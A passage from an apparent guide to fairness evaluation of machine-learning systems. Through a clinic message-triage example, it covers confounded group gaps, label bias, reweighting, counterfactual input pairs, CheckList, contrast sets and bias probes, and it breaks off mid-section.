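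The drawback is that small samples miss real weaknesses. In simulations with about 60 questions in each part and 41 properties, JANUS confirmed a true gap of 15 points only 3.8% of the time. The gap had to be 46 or 47 points for JANUS to confirm it in about 80% of trials. That JANUS confirmed nothing on LongBench v2 is therefore weak evidence that the model's errors there have no pattern.

The clinic would do better to search the 1,000 messages it already has for kinds of message the software often misfiles, then have its clinicians review new messages of those kinds. If the search suggested that the software misfiles a quarter of messages about repeat prescriptions, the clinic would need a random sample of about 290 new messages on that subject to measure the rate to within five percentage points.

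## What a gap between groups does and does not show

The clinic's software misfiles 30% of messages from second-language writers and 5% of messages from fluent writers. There are four possible explanations for this gap, and more than one can be true. The most obvious is that the software handles second-language writing badly. Another is that second-language writers send more messages of a kind that is hard to sort, whoever writes them. The clinicians may also have misread some of the second-language writers' messages, so that correct answers count as errors. Finally, the 1,000 test messages may not be typical of what each group sends.

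### Comparing like with like

To check whether the mix of cases explains the gap, the clinic can compare the two groups within each kind of message. One obvious way to divide the messages is by whether they contain a negation, since the software is four times as likely to fail on those that do.

| | Fluent writers | Second-language writers |
|---|---|---|
| Messages with a negation | 30 of 160 misfiled (19%) | 20 of 40 misfiled (50%) |
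| Messages without | 10 of 640 misfiled (1.6%) | 40 of 160 misfiled (25%) |

Negations occur in 20% of each group's messages, so they cannot explain the gap. Second-language writers also have the higher error rate in both rows. The error rate on fluent writers' messages with negations is only 19%, so even if every second-language message contained a negation, that would not account for an error rate of 30%.

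A difference in the mix of messages often explains part of a gap. Suppose half of the second-language messages contained a negation and the error rates in the table stayed the same. The group's overall error rate would be 37.5%, which is 32.5 points above the fluent writers' 5%. With the fluent writers' error rates, the same mix of messages would have an overall error rate of 10.2%. The mix would therefore account for about 5 points of the gap and leave about 27 unexplained. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) starts from a similar split to diagnose why a model performs worse on new data than on old.

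In the clinic's real data, the full 25-point gap remains. The share of urgent messages cannot explain the gap either, since it is 15% in both groups. But second-language messages may be longer, concern different complaints or contain more spelling mistakes, and the table cannot rule out these explanations.

### The same words, recorded differently

Two groups of speakers are hard to make comparable. *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) matched 2,141 clips of Black speakers with 2,141 clips of white speakers by age, gender and clip length. It measured the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. Across the five commercial systems mentioned earlier, the rate averaged 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers, and the gap was just as large on identical phrases.

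Identical phrases can still come from very different recordings. In *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance*, Li, Cohen and Pakhomov (2024) tested OpenAI's Whisper on taped interviews from Princeville, North Carolina, one of the towns in the earlier study. The word error rate was 56%, compared with 29% on 316 utterances by Princeville residents in a professionally recorded documentary. The two sets of speech differ in other ways, so the tape may not account for the whole difference. Koenecke and colleagues had linked Princeville's high error rates to its speakers' heavy use of dialect, but poor recordings may also have contributed.

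Newer systems still have gaps between accents. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 systems from 2021 to 2025 on eight datasets. In several of the datasets, everyone read the same text. The paper compared a standard accent with the accent that had the most errors in each dataset. The average gap ranged from 9 to 26 percentage points, and it narrowed significantly over time in only two datasets. Picking the worst accent from the results exaggerates the gap somewhat, for the same reason that a newly discovered slice looks worse than it is.

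### Errors in the reference labels

Unreliable labels can exaggerate a gap or hide part of it. Suppose the clinicians misread 20 second-language messages that the software filed correctly. The software's true error rate for this group would be 20%, not the measured 30%. If the clinicians and the software had instead both misread 20 messages in the same way, those errors would count as successes, and the true rate would be 40%.

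*Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (Parikh, Das and Feragen, 2025) measured this effect in a model that outlines tumours on breast scans. The dataset had two reference outlines for each tumour, one by experts and one by a machine, and the machine's were worse for younger women. The model's score, from 0 to 1, measured how closely its outlines overlapped with a reference. Against the machine's outlines, the average score was 0.056 lower for the youngest patients than for the oldest, and against the experts' outlines it was 0.040 lower. The machine's outlines had exaggerated the gap by 40%, but most of it was real.

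The researchers also trained a model on equal numbers of easy and hard cases from each age group, and the gap barely changed, at 0.036. They conclude that tumours in younger women are harder to learn in ways that counting hard cases does not capture. Training on the machine-generated outlines widened the gap to 0.066.

Machine-made labels can also make a trivial gap statistically significant. In *False Confidence*, Juni, Feragen and Parikh (2026) scored a model's outlines of the spine on 76 scans, first against experts' outlines and then against another model's. With the experts' outlines, none of 63 tests found a significant difference by sex, race or age. With the other model's outlines, 11 did, all of them for age, even though the gap between the best and worst age groups had shrunk from 2.7 points to 0.6. The two models had learned partly from the same expert labels and tended to agree,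 so scores varied much less from scan to scan and even a tiny gap could be significant.

Language models that act as judges are also less reliable in some languages than in others. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) found that they did best in European languages, followed by Asian and then African ones. In *BabelJudge* (2026), a judge that compared pairs of responses in Swahili was consistent only 48% of the time when the two responses swapped places. If an evaluator used this judge to compare a system's performance across languages, a gap might reflect the judge's weakness rather than the system's.

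The clinic could ask someone who speaks the patients' first language to relabel a random sample from each group, including messages the software appeared to get right. Where no expert is available, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) propose looking for labels that differ from a model's confident predictions. They caution in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* that these differences may reflect the model's own systematic mistakes.

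### Why the best possible model can have a gap

A gap in error rates can exist even when the labels are right, the sample is representative and the model is as good as it could be. For example, a program might predict which patients will need hospital treatment. On the information available, some patients have a 5% risk and others a 40% risk. If a missed case and a false alarm count equally, the best prediction for every patient is "no", which will be wrong for 5% of the lower-risk patients and 40% of the higher-risk patients. The error rate is then 8.5% in a group where 10% of patients are at the higher risk, and 22.5% in a group where half of them are.

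The difference reflects a real disparity in health, perhaps caused by poverty. With the same information, the program could equalise the error rates only by making needless mistakes in the healthier group. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) therefore argues that equal performance is an unreliable measure of fairness when data accurately represent an unequal population.

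They make the argument general with causal diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. Each diagram includes a person's group, the inputs that the model receives and the true outcome. Sometimes the inputs cause the outcome, as smoking causes disease. Sometimes the outcome causes the inputs, as an illness causes the symptoms that a patient reports. The groups can differ at several points:

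| Difference between groups | Illustration | What accounts for the gap if the model isn't told the group |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift: different inputs, but the same risk for given inputs | One group smokes more | The inputs |
| Outcome shift: the same inputs, but different risks | One group breathes more polluted air, which nobody recorded | Neither inputs nor outcome alone |
| Label shift: different rates of illness, but the same symptoms for a given illness | One group has more flu | The outcome |
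| Presentation shift: the same rates of illness, but different symptoms | One group describes chest pain in other words | Neither inputs nor outcome alone |

Pfohl and colleagues show that in each of these settings, even the best possible model may perform better for one group than the other. Such a gap differs from one that a better model would remove. In every setting except covariate shift, telling the model which group a person belongs to should improve its predictions. If second-language patients describe the same complaint differently, the clinic's software might do better by taking that into account.

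### Reweighting the comparison

Pfohl and colleagues recommend supplementing the usual comparison with one that adjusts for a chosen property, *V*. The evaluator recalculates the model's performance on the whole population, giving each case a weight proportional to the probability that someone with that value of *V* belongs to the group in question. This makes the population resemble the group in *V*. The evaluator then computes

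*T* = the group's own performance − the weighted performance of the whole population.

If *V* fully accounts for the group's difference from the population, *T* is zero. At the clinic, let *V* be whether a message contains a negation. Second-language writers sent 20% of the messages with a negation and 20% of those without, so every message gets the same weight. The weighted error rate is therefore the same as the unweighted rate, 10%, and *T* is 30% − 10% = 20 points. This is less than the 25-point gap between the groups because *T* compares second-language writers with the whole population, which includes them.

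Testing whether *T* differs from zero is a form of conditional independence test. It checks whether, among cases with the same *V*, a person's group still gives information about the model's score and the true outcome. If *V* is all of the model's inputs and the group is not one of them, the test shows whether knowing the group would help predict the outcome. If *V* is the model's score, the test shows whether people with a predicted risk of, say, 30% have the same actual risk in every group.

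Pfohl and colleagues tested the method on simulated data, with 50,000 training cases and 20,000 test cases in each setting. Adjusting for the outcome removed the differences between groups only under label shift, and only when the model wasn't given the group as an input. Adjusting for the inputs removed them under covariate shift, as the theory predicted. It also removed them whenever the groups' inputs hardly overlapped, whatever the cause of the difference.

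That exception matters to the clinic, because the wording of a message often shows whether its author is writing in a second language. If the clinic adjusted for the full text, nearly all the weight would go to the second-language messages, and *T* would be close to zero however badly the software handled them. The clinic would learn more by adjusting for a few properties that both groups' messages share, such as length and type of complaint.

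The researchers also used Californian census records. One task was to predict which of about 950,000 people earned over $50,000. The share who did ranged from 20% of Hispanic people to 50% of white people. Inputs such as age, education and occupation explained much of the difference in performance between groups. The other task was to predict who had public health insurance. There, the inputs generally did not explain the differences, and adding race or ethnicity improved predictions for nearly every group. Because nobody knows the true causal structure of these data, the results illustrate the method but do not confirm its conclusions.

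Adjustment can also hide a poor fit in the model. Suppose second-language patients often write about diabetes, and the software misfiles many diabetes messages, whoever sends them, because its training data included few. The type of complaint would then account for the gap, even though more training data might have removed it. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish these situations.

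### Samples that leave people out

Both the plain comparison and the adjusted one can mislead if people's chance of being included in the data depends on their outcomes. In one of the simulations, people with the outcome had a 50% chance of inclusion if they belonged to one group and 25% if they belonged to the other. People without the outcome had an 80% chance in both groups. Something similar could happen if ill people in one group found it harder to get an appointment.

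Of the people with a true risk of 50% who enter the data, only 38% in the first group and 24% in the second have the outcome. A model given each person's group will learn these rates and will look accurate for both groups on any test data collected the same way. But in the full population it will underestimate the risk for both groups, and more severely for the second. A conditional independence test based on the model's score would not detect this, because within the selected data a given score corresponds to the same outcome rate in both groups.

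The evaluator needs either a separate, representative sample or a justified assumption about how selection worked. Selection is less harmful when inclusion depends only on the inputs and the group, because the best model that uses both will still predict the right risks in the full population.

### What adjustment can remove

Some researchers count any difference in performance as bias. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021) defines bias this way, so a gap still counts as bias after it has been explained. A practical reason to take this view is that members of the worst-served group are the most likely to be harmed by an error. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (Kutzner, Kacperski and colleagues, 2026) recommends reporting results for that group for this reason. The paper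 is about simulated survey respondents, but the reasoning also applies at the clinic, where sending an urgent message to the wrong queue does the patient the same harm whether or not the message was hard to sort.

Adjustment can also remove the disadvantage that the evaluator set out to measure. Mojarad and Tang (2026), in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, studied two dialect features in 10,036 utterances by 223 speakers. Leaving out "is" or "are", as in "She happy", raised the error rate of whole utterances, while shortening words, as in "tes'" for "test", mainly affected the shortened word. If an auditor compared only Black and white speakers who used such features equally often, the gap would probably shrink. In the study by Koenecke and colleagues, Black speakers in Rochester, New York, used few dialect features, and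 their error rates were close to those of white speakers. A smaller gap after this adjustment would help explain how the systems fail many Black speakers, but it would not show that the systems serve Black and white speakers equally well.

Adjusting for tape quality is different, because the recording equipment is not part of how anyone speaks. *Differential Subgroup Discovery* (2026) warns that a causal reading of a group difference may fail if the analyst includes variables that come after the supposed cause, or omits important ones that affect both group and outcome. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) describes methods that separate legitimate from illegitimate paths between a person's group and an outcome, but someone still has to decide which paths are legitimate. At the clinic, spelling mistakes partly result from writing in a second language, so adjusting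 for them would hide some of what the clinic wants to know.

The disagreement is fairly narrow, because Pfohl and colleagues want evaluators to report adjusted comparisons alongside unadjusted ones, and they assume that accurate prediction for each group is the right goal. If the labels and the sample are sound, the unadjusted error rates are enough to justify having a nurse check second-language messages now. The adjusted comparison matters more when the clinic chooses a fix. If the gap disappears among messages about the same complaint, the software may need more examples of that complaint. If the gap remains, the wording is a more likely cause, and the clinic could test this by submitting the same complaint in fluent and second-language versions.

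## Building pairs of inputs that differ in one respect

Suppose a patient writes to a clinic, "I have had chest pain since this morning", and the clinic's software files the message as urgent. To test whether the quality of the English affects the label, a tester sends the complaint again as "I have pain in chest since this morning". The two messages form a counterfactual pair because they report the same symptom and start time and differ only in wording. If the second message gets a less urgent label once, the wording may not be the cause, because some models give different answers to the same message on different runs.

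Even a consistent difference is informative only if the edit changed nothing except the fluency. If the tester had written "I have pain in chest from morning", a clinician might have read it as pain that comes every morning. The correct label might then be different, and the software might have been right to change its answer.

### Four ways to make a pair

The simplest way to build a pair is to swap a word. A program can replace "husband" with "wife" in thousands of messages, though it often has to change other words too, such as "his" to "her". *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification* (2022) therefore swaps several identity words in a text at once.

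A tester can also write a template, a sentence with blanks, and fill the blanks from lists. "My (relative) has had (symptom) for (period)", with four relatives, ten symptoms and five periods, gives 200 messages. These form 50 sets of four, and the messages in each set differ only in the relative. In *Exposing the Unsaid*, Pelossi, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2026) start from prompts such as "She decided to work as" and replace "She" with names from a list. A language model can write the list, but a person then edits it, because the model's own biases might affect the choice of names.

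People can rewrite whole passages. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid workers to reverse the verdict of film reviews with small edits. One worker turned "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" into "one of the wildest". The researchers rejected about 2% of the rewrites and approved none for 60 of the 2,500 reviews.

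Language models can now do the rewriting, with mixed results. In *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked three models to find the words that most influenced a classifier's answer and replace them so that the answer would change. In English, 87 to 92% of the edits changed the answer when the classifier's task was to name a sentence's topic, but only 43 to 51% did when it was to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

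### What can go wrong with a pair

A pair meant to show bias has to meet four requirements, and an edit can easily break any of them.

| Requirement | Clinic pair that fails | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Both versions are fluent | "The nurse called her" / "The nurse called his" | A program swapped "her" for "his" where the sentence needs "him" |
| Both are plausible | "I'm Anna and I'm 12 weeks pregnant" / "I'm Peter and I'm 12 weeks pregnant" | The clinic rarely receives messages like the second |
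| The right answer is the same | "I'm 25 and my chest hurts" / "I'm 75 and my chest hurts" | Age affects the risk |
| Nothing else has changed | "Regards, Emily" / "Regards, Mohammed" | The tester meant to change only the sex, but the name also suggests a different religion |

Software can check some qualities of an edit. Wang and colleagues scored how similar each edit was in meaning to the original and how predictable its wording was to a language model, a rough measure of fluency. Neither score shows whether the right answer is still the same. Some edits in their study contradicted themselves, for instance by stating both that an event happened and that it was prohibited. Others only inserted a "not", which often left the topic unchanged. In the topic task, the models returned the original text 6.7% of the time.

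Edits that each look fine can still share a style. *Detecting Local Insights from Global Labels* (2019) found that the rewritten film reviews, taken together, used distinctly different language from the originals. A model could respond to that style instead of the intended change. Rewriting both inputs in a pair reduces this risk because the pair no longer contrasts edited text with original text.

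### CheckList

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) made pairs part of CheckList, a general testing routine adapted from software engineering. The tester lists the capabilities a system needs, such as handling negation, names and typing errors, and writes tests for each.

In an invariance test, the edit should not change the output. If a traveller tweets that an airline should fly to Cuba, changing "Cuba" to "Canada" should not alter the sentiment a program detects. In a directional test, the edit should change the output in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one. Adding "You are lame" to a tweet should not make its detected sentiment more positive. Neither test needs labelled data, because the tester compares the two outputs with each other rather than with a correct answer.

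Ribeiro and colleagues tried such edits on three commercial sentiment services in late 2019. They counted an invariance test as failed if the answer changed and its probability moved by more than 0.1.

| Edit | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a place name | 7.0% failed | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Change a person's name | 2.4% | 15.1% | 9.1% |
| Swap two neighbouring letters | 5.6% | 10.2% | 10.4% |
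| Add a negative phrase | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% |

In Amazon's and Microsoft's systems, typing errors changed the answer more often than new names did. A change in the answer after a name swap may show only that the system is unstable, so testers also need control edits unrelated to the feature under test.

A program that labeled every message as routine would pass every invariance test. CheckList includes a third kind of test to catch this failure, made of simple examples with known answers, such as "The food is not poor."

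Two user studies suggest that the routine helps. In one, the team behind Microsoft's service, who had already tested it heavily, spent about five hours with CheckList. They devised some 30 tests, ran about 20 and found many bugs they had not known about. In the other, Ribeiro and colleagues divided 18 people with experience in language technology into three groups of six and had them spend two hours testing a model that detects duplicate questions.

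| Average per person | No guidance | List of capabilities | List and template tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Examples per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Bugs worth fixing | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Most of the increase in bugs found came from the list of capabilities, and the template tools added little. Participants rated the severity of their own bugs, but a newcomer who rated them again got nearly identical totals. Participants had little time, so they wrote only simple examples with known answers. The experiment therefore supports working through a list of capabilities, but it isn't evidence for invariance or directional tests.

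### When a small edit changes the right answer

For some pairs, the output should change. "The tablets have helped" and "The tablets have not helped" differ by one word, and a system that classifies them the same way has probably missed the difference in meaning. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) built test sets from such edits. A contrast set is a group of inputs close to an original test item, usually with a different correct answer. In one film review, for example, they changed "copious" gags to "hilarious" ones, and a film that "fails miserably" to connect with its audience to one that creates a deep connection.

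Experts wrote the edits for ten existing datasets, mostly without looking at any model's output, so that the edits would not target one model's weaknesses. For four of the datasets, researchers who had not written the edits also took the test.

| Task | Model, original items | Model, edited items | People, original items | People, edited items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 93.8 | 84.2 | 94.3 | 93.9 |
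| Whether a statement supports a claim | 90.3 | 85.7 | 91.5 | 90.3 |
| Working out who or what a passage refers to | 70.5 | 55.4 | 95.2 | 88.4 |
| Applying a described cause and effect | 47.7 | 32.5 | 76.0 | 73.0 |

On film reviews, people did about as well on the edited items as on the originals, so difficulty does not explain the model's drop. In the third task, people's scores fell by 6.8 points and the model's by 15.1, so the edits there may have been harder. Gardner and colleagues also counted how often the model got every version of an item right, which it did for 77.8% of the film reviews. They caution that a contrast set can reveal a weakness but cannot prove that a model has none, since nobody can write every possible edit.

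Later sentiment models had similar trouble. Zhao, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *SynthEval*, tested a model with 92.4% accuracy on a standard benchmark. When they followed sentences such as "I thought this book was awful" with "I was wrong", its accuracy was about 10%.

### Counterfactual token fairness

Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, turned the word swap into a formal requirement. Let *f*(*x*) be the score, from 0 to 1, that a classifier gives a text *x*. Let Φ(*x*) be the set of texts that result from swapping an identity word in *x*, such as "gay", for another on a chosen list, such as "straight". The classifier satisfies counterfactual token fairness, with tolerance ε, if

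|*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′)| ≤ ε for every text *x* and every *x*′ in Φ(*x*).

A token is a unit of text, here usually a word. The gap is the average of the left-hand side over many texts, and it measures how far a classifier falls short.

Garg and colleagues trained a classifier on 160,000 Wikipedia comments that people had labelled toxic or not. Then they tried several remedies. One replaced every identity word on a training list with the same placeholder. Another added a penalty during training whenever the classifier scored the two members of a pair differently. These are some of the resulting toxicity scores:

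| Sentence | Ordinary classifier | Placeholder | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some people are gay | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| Some people are straight | 0.02 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| Some people are Muslim | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| Some people are Christian | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.14 |

The placeholder makes the first two sentences score the same, so the pair passes, but the classifier now rates both harmless sentences as probably toxic. Equal treatment of a pair does not make either answer right. ("Christian" was not on the training list, so the placeholder never replaced it.)

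On short, non-toxic comments from another forum, the ordinary classifier had an average gap of 0.140. The placeholder reduced the gap to zero, and the strongest penalty reduced it to 0.002. Both remedies helped much less with identity words left out of training, for which the gap was 0.091 with the ordinary classifier, 0.090 with the placeholder and 0.076 with the penalty.

Some pairs should not get equal scores. "That's so gay" is a common insult, and "That's so straight" is not. A harmless comment about "black power" may become toxic if a program changes the phrase to "white power". Garg and colleagues call these asymmetric counterfactuals. They focused on non-toxic comments because they expected those to produce fewer such pairs, although the "black power" example shows that non-toxic comments can produce them too.

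Forcing equal scores on asymmetric pairs makes a classifier miss some toxic comments. The classifier with the strongest penalty missed 83 toxic comments with identity words that the ordinary one had caught, and correctly classified 20 that the ordinary one had got wrong. One of the researchers judged that 27 of the 83, about a third, had asymmetric counterparts, so the penalty must also have weakened the classifier in other ways.

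### Changing the person instead of the text

The similar name "counterfactual fairness" belongs to an earlier and broader idea. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, ask whether a decision about a person would have been the same if that person had belonged to a different group. To answer, an analyst needs a causal model of how group membership affects everything else in the person's record. In the notation of *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a prediction *ŷ* is counterfactually fair if

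*P*(*ŷ*ₐ(*u*) | *x*, *a*) = *P*(*ŷ*ₐ′(*u*) | *x*, *a*),

where *a* is the person's actual group, *a*′ is another group, *x* is the rest of the record, and *u* stands for background factors that neither the group nor the record causes.

Suppose the clinic predicts who needs a check-up from the number of visits each patient made last year. Patients book by telephone, so second-language patients make two fewer visits than they would if they were fluent. If one of them made three visits, changing only the language in her record leaves her visits at three, but in the causal model she would have made five if she had been fluent.

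The simple swap and Kusner and colleagues' test can give opposite results. A program that ignores language and counts visits passes the swap but fails their test, because it treats three visits differently from five. A program that adds two visits to every second-language patient's total fails the swap but passes their test, because it counts five visits in both worlds.

The broader test can detect disadvantages that reach a model through other parts of the record. But nobody can observe the life the patient would have had as a fluent speaker, so the result depends on the causal model. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that an analyst must first choose which alternative worlds to consider. Garg and colleagues note that many social scientists regard race as socially constructed, which makes it doubtful that anyone can change a person's race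 and hold the rest constant. Swapping a word is a well-defined operation, but it tests only the model's response to that word.

### Early probes for bias

Between 2018 and 2021, researchers built many collections of pairs to look for social bias, and the systems they tested are now old.

Some of these probes concerned disability. A pair might compare "My neighbour is a tall person" with "My neighbour is a deaf person", neither of which is hostile. *Social Biases in NLP Models as Barriers for Persons with Disabilities* (Hutchinson et al., 2020) found bias in two text classifiers, and its strength depended on how a sentence mentioned the disability. The paper also found biases in a public collection of text that probably explain the models' behaviour. *Identification of Bias Against People with Disabilities in Sentiment Analysis* (Venkit and Wilson, 2021) tested four sentiment tools and two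 toxicity models with 1,126 sentences. All six gave more negative scores to sentences that mentioned disability.

Other probes used pronouns and occupations. In "The surgeon told the visitor that she would operate on Monday", the pronoun refers to the surgeon, whether it is "she" or "he". Matching pronouns to people is called coreference resolution. *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Rudinger et al., 2018) introduced the Winogender sentences, which are sets of sentences that differ only in the pronoun's gender. One system linked the male and neutral pronouns to "The surgeon" but not the female one. All three systems in the study showed gender bias, and the strength of the bias for each occupation was correlated with real employment statistics.

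*Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution: Evaluation and Debiasing Methods* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2018) presents WinoBias, a set of 3,160 sentences about 40 occupations. The person the pronoun refers to fits a gender stereotype, such as a female nurse, in half of the sentences and goes against one in the other half. The difference in accuracy between the halves measures the bias. In some sentences, such as "The nurse phoned the mechanic and thanked her", grammar alone determines who the pronoun refers to, while others require knowledge of the situation.

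Ribeiro and colleagues found a large effect of this kind in a model that answers questions about a passage. Given "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and asked who is a doctor, the model wrongly chose the man in 89.1% of such cases. With the genders reversed, it wrongly chose the woman in only 3.2%. For "secretary", it wrongly chose the man in 4.0% of cases and the woman in 60.5%.

CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, both from around 2020, test whether a language model assigns stereotypes a higher probability than their alternatives. A pair might be "My grandmother can't use a computer" and "My niece can't use a computer". CrowS-Pairs compares the probabilities of the words that the two sentences share, so that the rarity of "niece" does not affect the result. The first models tested on it favoured the more stereotyped sentence in more than half of the pairs. StereoSet adds a meaningless option to check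 whether the model prefers sensible sentences.

### Faulty pairs and fragile templates

Many of these pairs were flawed. *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs* (Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2021 critique by Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues, which found poor definitions, logical failures and misaligned pairs in StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs, WinoBias and Winogender. A misaligned pair might compare a nationality with a religion, making it impossible to tell which difference the model responded to.

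Gautam, Steuer and colleagues (2024), in *WinoPron*, found typing errors in Winogender, sentences that broke the dataset's own rules, and different grammatical forms treated as equivalent. Mixing grammatical forms matters because every model they tested had more trouble with object pronouns such as "him", so if one gender's pronouns appear more often as objects, a difference in grammar can look like gender bias. They corrected the sentences and published a new set.

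Even sound templates can give unstable results. *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable* (2022) reworded existing templates by hand without changing their meaning. In sentiment analysis, 33% of the reworded templates led to a different conclusion about gender bias. In toxicity detection, the measured bias changed by up to 127%. A developer looking for the least biased of several models could therefore pick a different model depending on trivial differences in wording.

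Kohankhaki and colleagues found a more systematic distortion. They put racial labels into templates such as "It was a splendid show of (race) heritage" and had language models classify the sentiment. For each group, they compared the rate at which a model labelled positive or neutral sentences negative with the average across groups. On one of their three datasets, the rate for sentences that said "White" was significantly above average in most models, and sentences about African Americans often showed a similar pattern. The pattern appeared both in models trained for the task and in models that were only prompted.

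The researchers doubt that the models are really biased against white people. They suspect what linguists call markedness, the habit of stating a characteristic only when it departs from an assumed default. American writers often mention that a chief executive is Black or female, but seldom that one is white or male. "A White cartoonist" is therefore an unusual phrase, and a model may handle it badly. The models showed similar irregularities for the default groups in gender and sexuality, which supports this explanation, but a proper test would require training a model on text that always states race. Another possible explanation is that text calling someone white is often about racial conflict, and the models have learned that association.

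The distortion can hide real bias as well as create the appearance of it. If the wording of the "White" version raises its rate of false negative labels by five points, and real bias raises the rate for the "Black" version by the same amount, the pair will show no difference. Kohankhaki and colleagues suggest adding a version that names no group, such as "a CEO" beside "a White CEO". This helps only partly, because readers and models may interpret "a CEO" as various kinds of people. Where the data exist, a better option is to use texts whose writers' groups are known from other records.

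### Results from newer models

The scores of classifiers from 2018 to 2021 are weak evidence about current language models, but some of the problems with the tests remain. An earlier version of *The Impact of Unstated Norms in Bias Analysis of Language Models* (Kohankhaki et al., 2024) measured the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest rates of false negative labels. The gap averaged 20.7 percentage points for Llama-2-13B and 2.0 for the newer Llama-3-8B. That suggests progress, but OPT-125M, a much smaller model from 2022, had a gap of only 3.9 points. The 2026 version adds Qwen2.5 and Gemma, and most of its results from prompted models still show elevated rates for both White and African American sentences.

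Newer models also respond differently when a prompt looks like a test. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) varied how much a prompt resembled a benchmark question and how prominent gender was in it. Prompts that looked like tests made the models more likely to write "they" and less likely to write "he". A probe written in the style of a benchmark may therefore miss a bias that appears in ordinary use.

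Different probes can also give conflicting results for the same model. Morehouse, Swaroop and Pan argue in *Rethinking LLM Bias Probing Using Lessons from the Social Sciences* that the field has no principled way to choose between them or to predict which results will carry over to real users. For the clinic, the safest pairs consist of a real message and an edited version of it, both sent in the form patients' messages normally take. Clinicians should label both versions without knowing which is the original, because they may disagree with the tester about whether the edit changed the urgency.

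## Measuring whether the change mattered

Once the clinic has pairs of messages that report the same complaint, one in fluent English and one in second-language English, it has to decide what counts as a difference between the outputs. Suppose its software is a language model that answers yes or no to the question "Is this message urgent?" The model gives "yes" a probability of 95% for the fluent version of one message and 85% for the second-language version. "Yes" is the more probable answer both times, but the probability of "no" triples from 5% to 15%.

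### Flips, divergence and direction

The flip rate is the share of counterfactual pairs on which the answer changes. Anyone can compute it for a commercial product, because it requires only the answers. But if the software always returns the more probable of two answers, the flip rate misses every shift in probability that stays on one side of 50%.

A divergence compares the probabilities themselves. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from one set of answer probabilities, *P*, to another, *Q*, is

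KL(*P*‖*Q*) = Σ *P*(*k*) log₂(*P*(*k*)/*Q*(*k*)),

where the sum runs over the possible answers *k*. It has no upper limit, and its value changes if *P* and *Q* trade places. The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids both problems by comparing each set with their average, *M*:

JSD = ½ KL(*P*‖*M*) + ½ KL(*Q*‖*M*).

For the clinic's pair, *M* is 90% "yes" and 10% "no". The two KL terms are 0.024 and 0.018, and their average, the JSD, is about 0.02 bits on a scale from 0 to 1.

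Divergence is never negative, so it does not show which way the answer moved. To measure direction, analysts use the log-odds of "yes", ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of "yes". The log-odds are 0 when *p* is 50% and rise as "yes" becomes more likely.

| Probability of "yes" | Flip? | JSD | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% to 85% | No | 0.021 bits | −1.21 |
| 55% to 45% | Yes | 0.007 bits | −0.40 |

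By the other two measures, the pair that flips has changed less than the pair that does not.

A regression combines many pairs into one signed figure. Let *d*ᵢ be +1 if the tester made message *i* less fluent and −1 if the tester made it more fluent, and let Δᵢ be the resulting change in log-odds. Fitting

Δᵢ = β*d*ᵢ + εᵢ

gives a coefficient β, the average shift that goes with less fluent English, while εᵢ is the variation left over. If half of the messages moved up by 0.4 and half moved down by 0.4, β would be zero, even though every pair had a positive divergence.

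### Every edit also changes the wording

None of these measures shows what caused the change. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, point out that an attribute such as gender can enter a prompt only through words. Each edit therefore changes the attribute and the wording together, which epidemiologists call a compound treatment. A tester can change a patient from male to female by editing a pronoun, a stated sex or a name, and a model may respond differently to each. The effect of the patient's gender has no single value until the tester specifies the wording, and some of the measured effect may come from the wording alone.

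The remedy is to use control edits, which change the wording but should not change the answer. Yang and colleagues took 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a benchmark in the style of medical licensing exams, after removing questions in which gender was medically relevant. They swapped the patient's gender in each question, and separately had GPT-5.2 paraphrase one sentence of the original. Two versions of DeepSeek-R1, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, then answered all the questions.

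| Model | Flips after gender swap | Flips after paraphrase | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 14.9% | 14.1% | 0.27 |
| 70 billion parameters | 7.4% | 6.0% | 0.04 |

In the paper's opening example, swapping gender affected the smaller model little more than paraphrasing did. Without the paraphrases for comparison, a reader could have taken the 14.9% figure as strong evidence of gender bias. But the larger model responded slightly more to gender swaps than to paraphrasing, so the example does not show that gender never matters.

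### Matching the control to the edit

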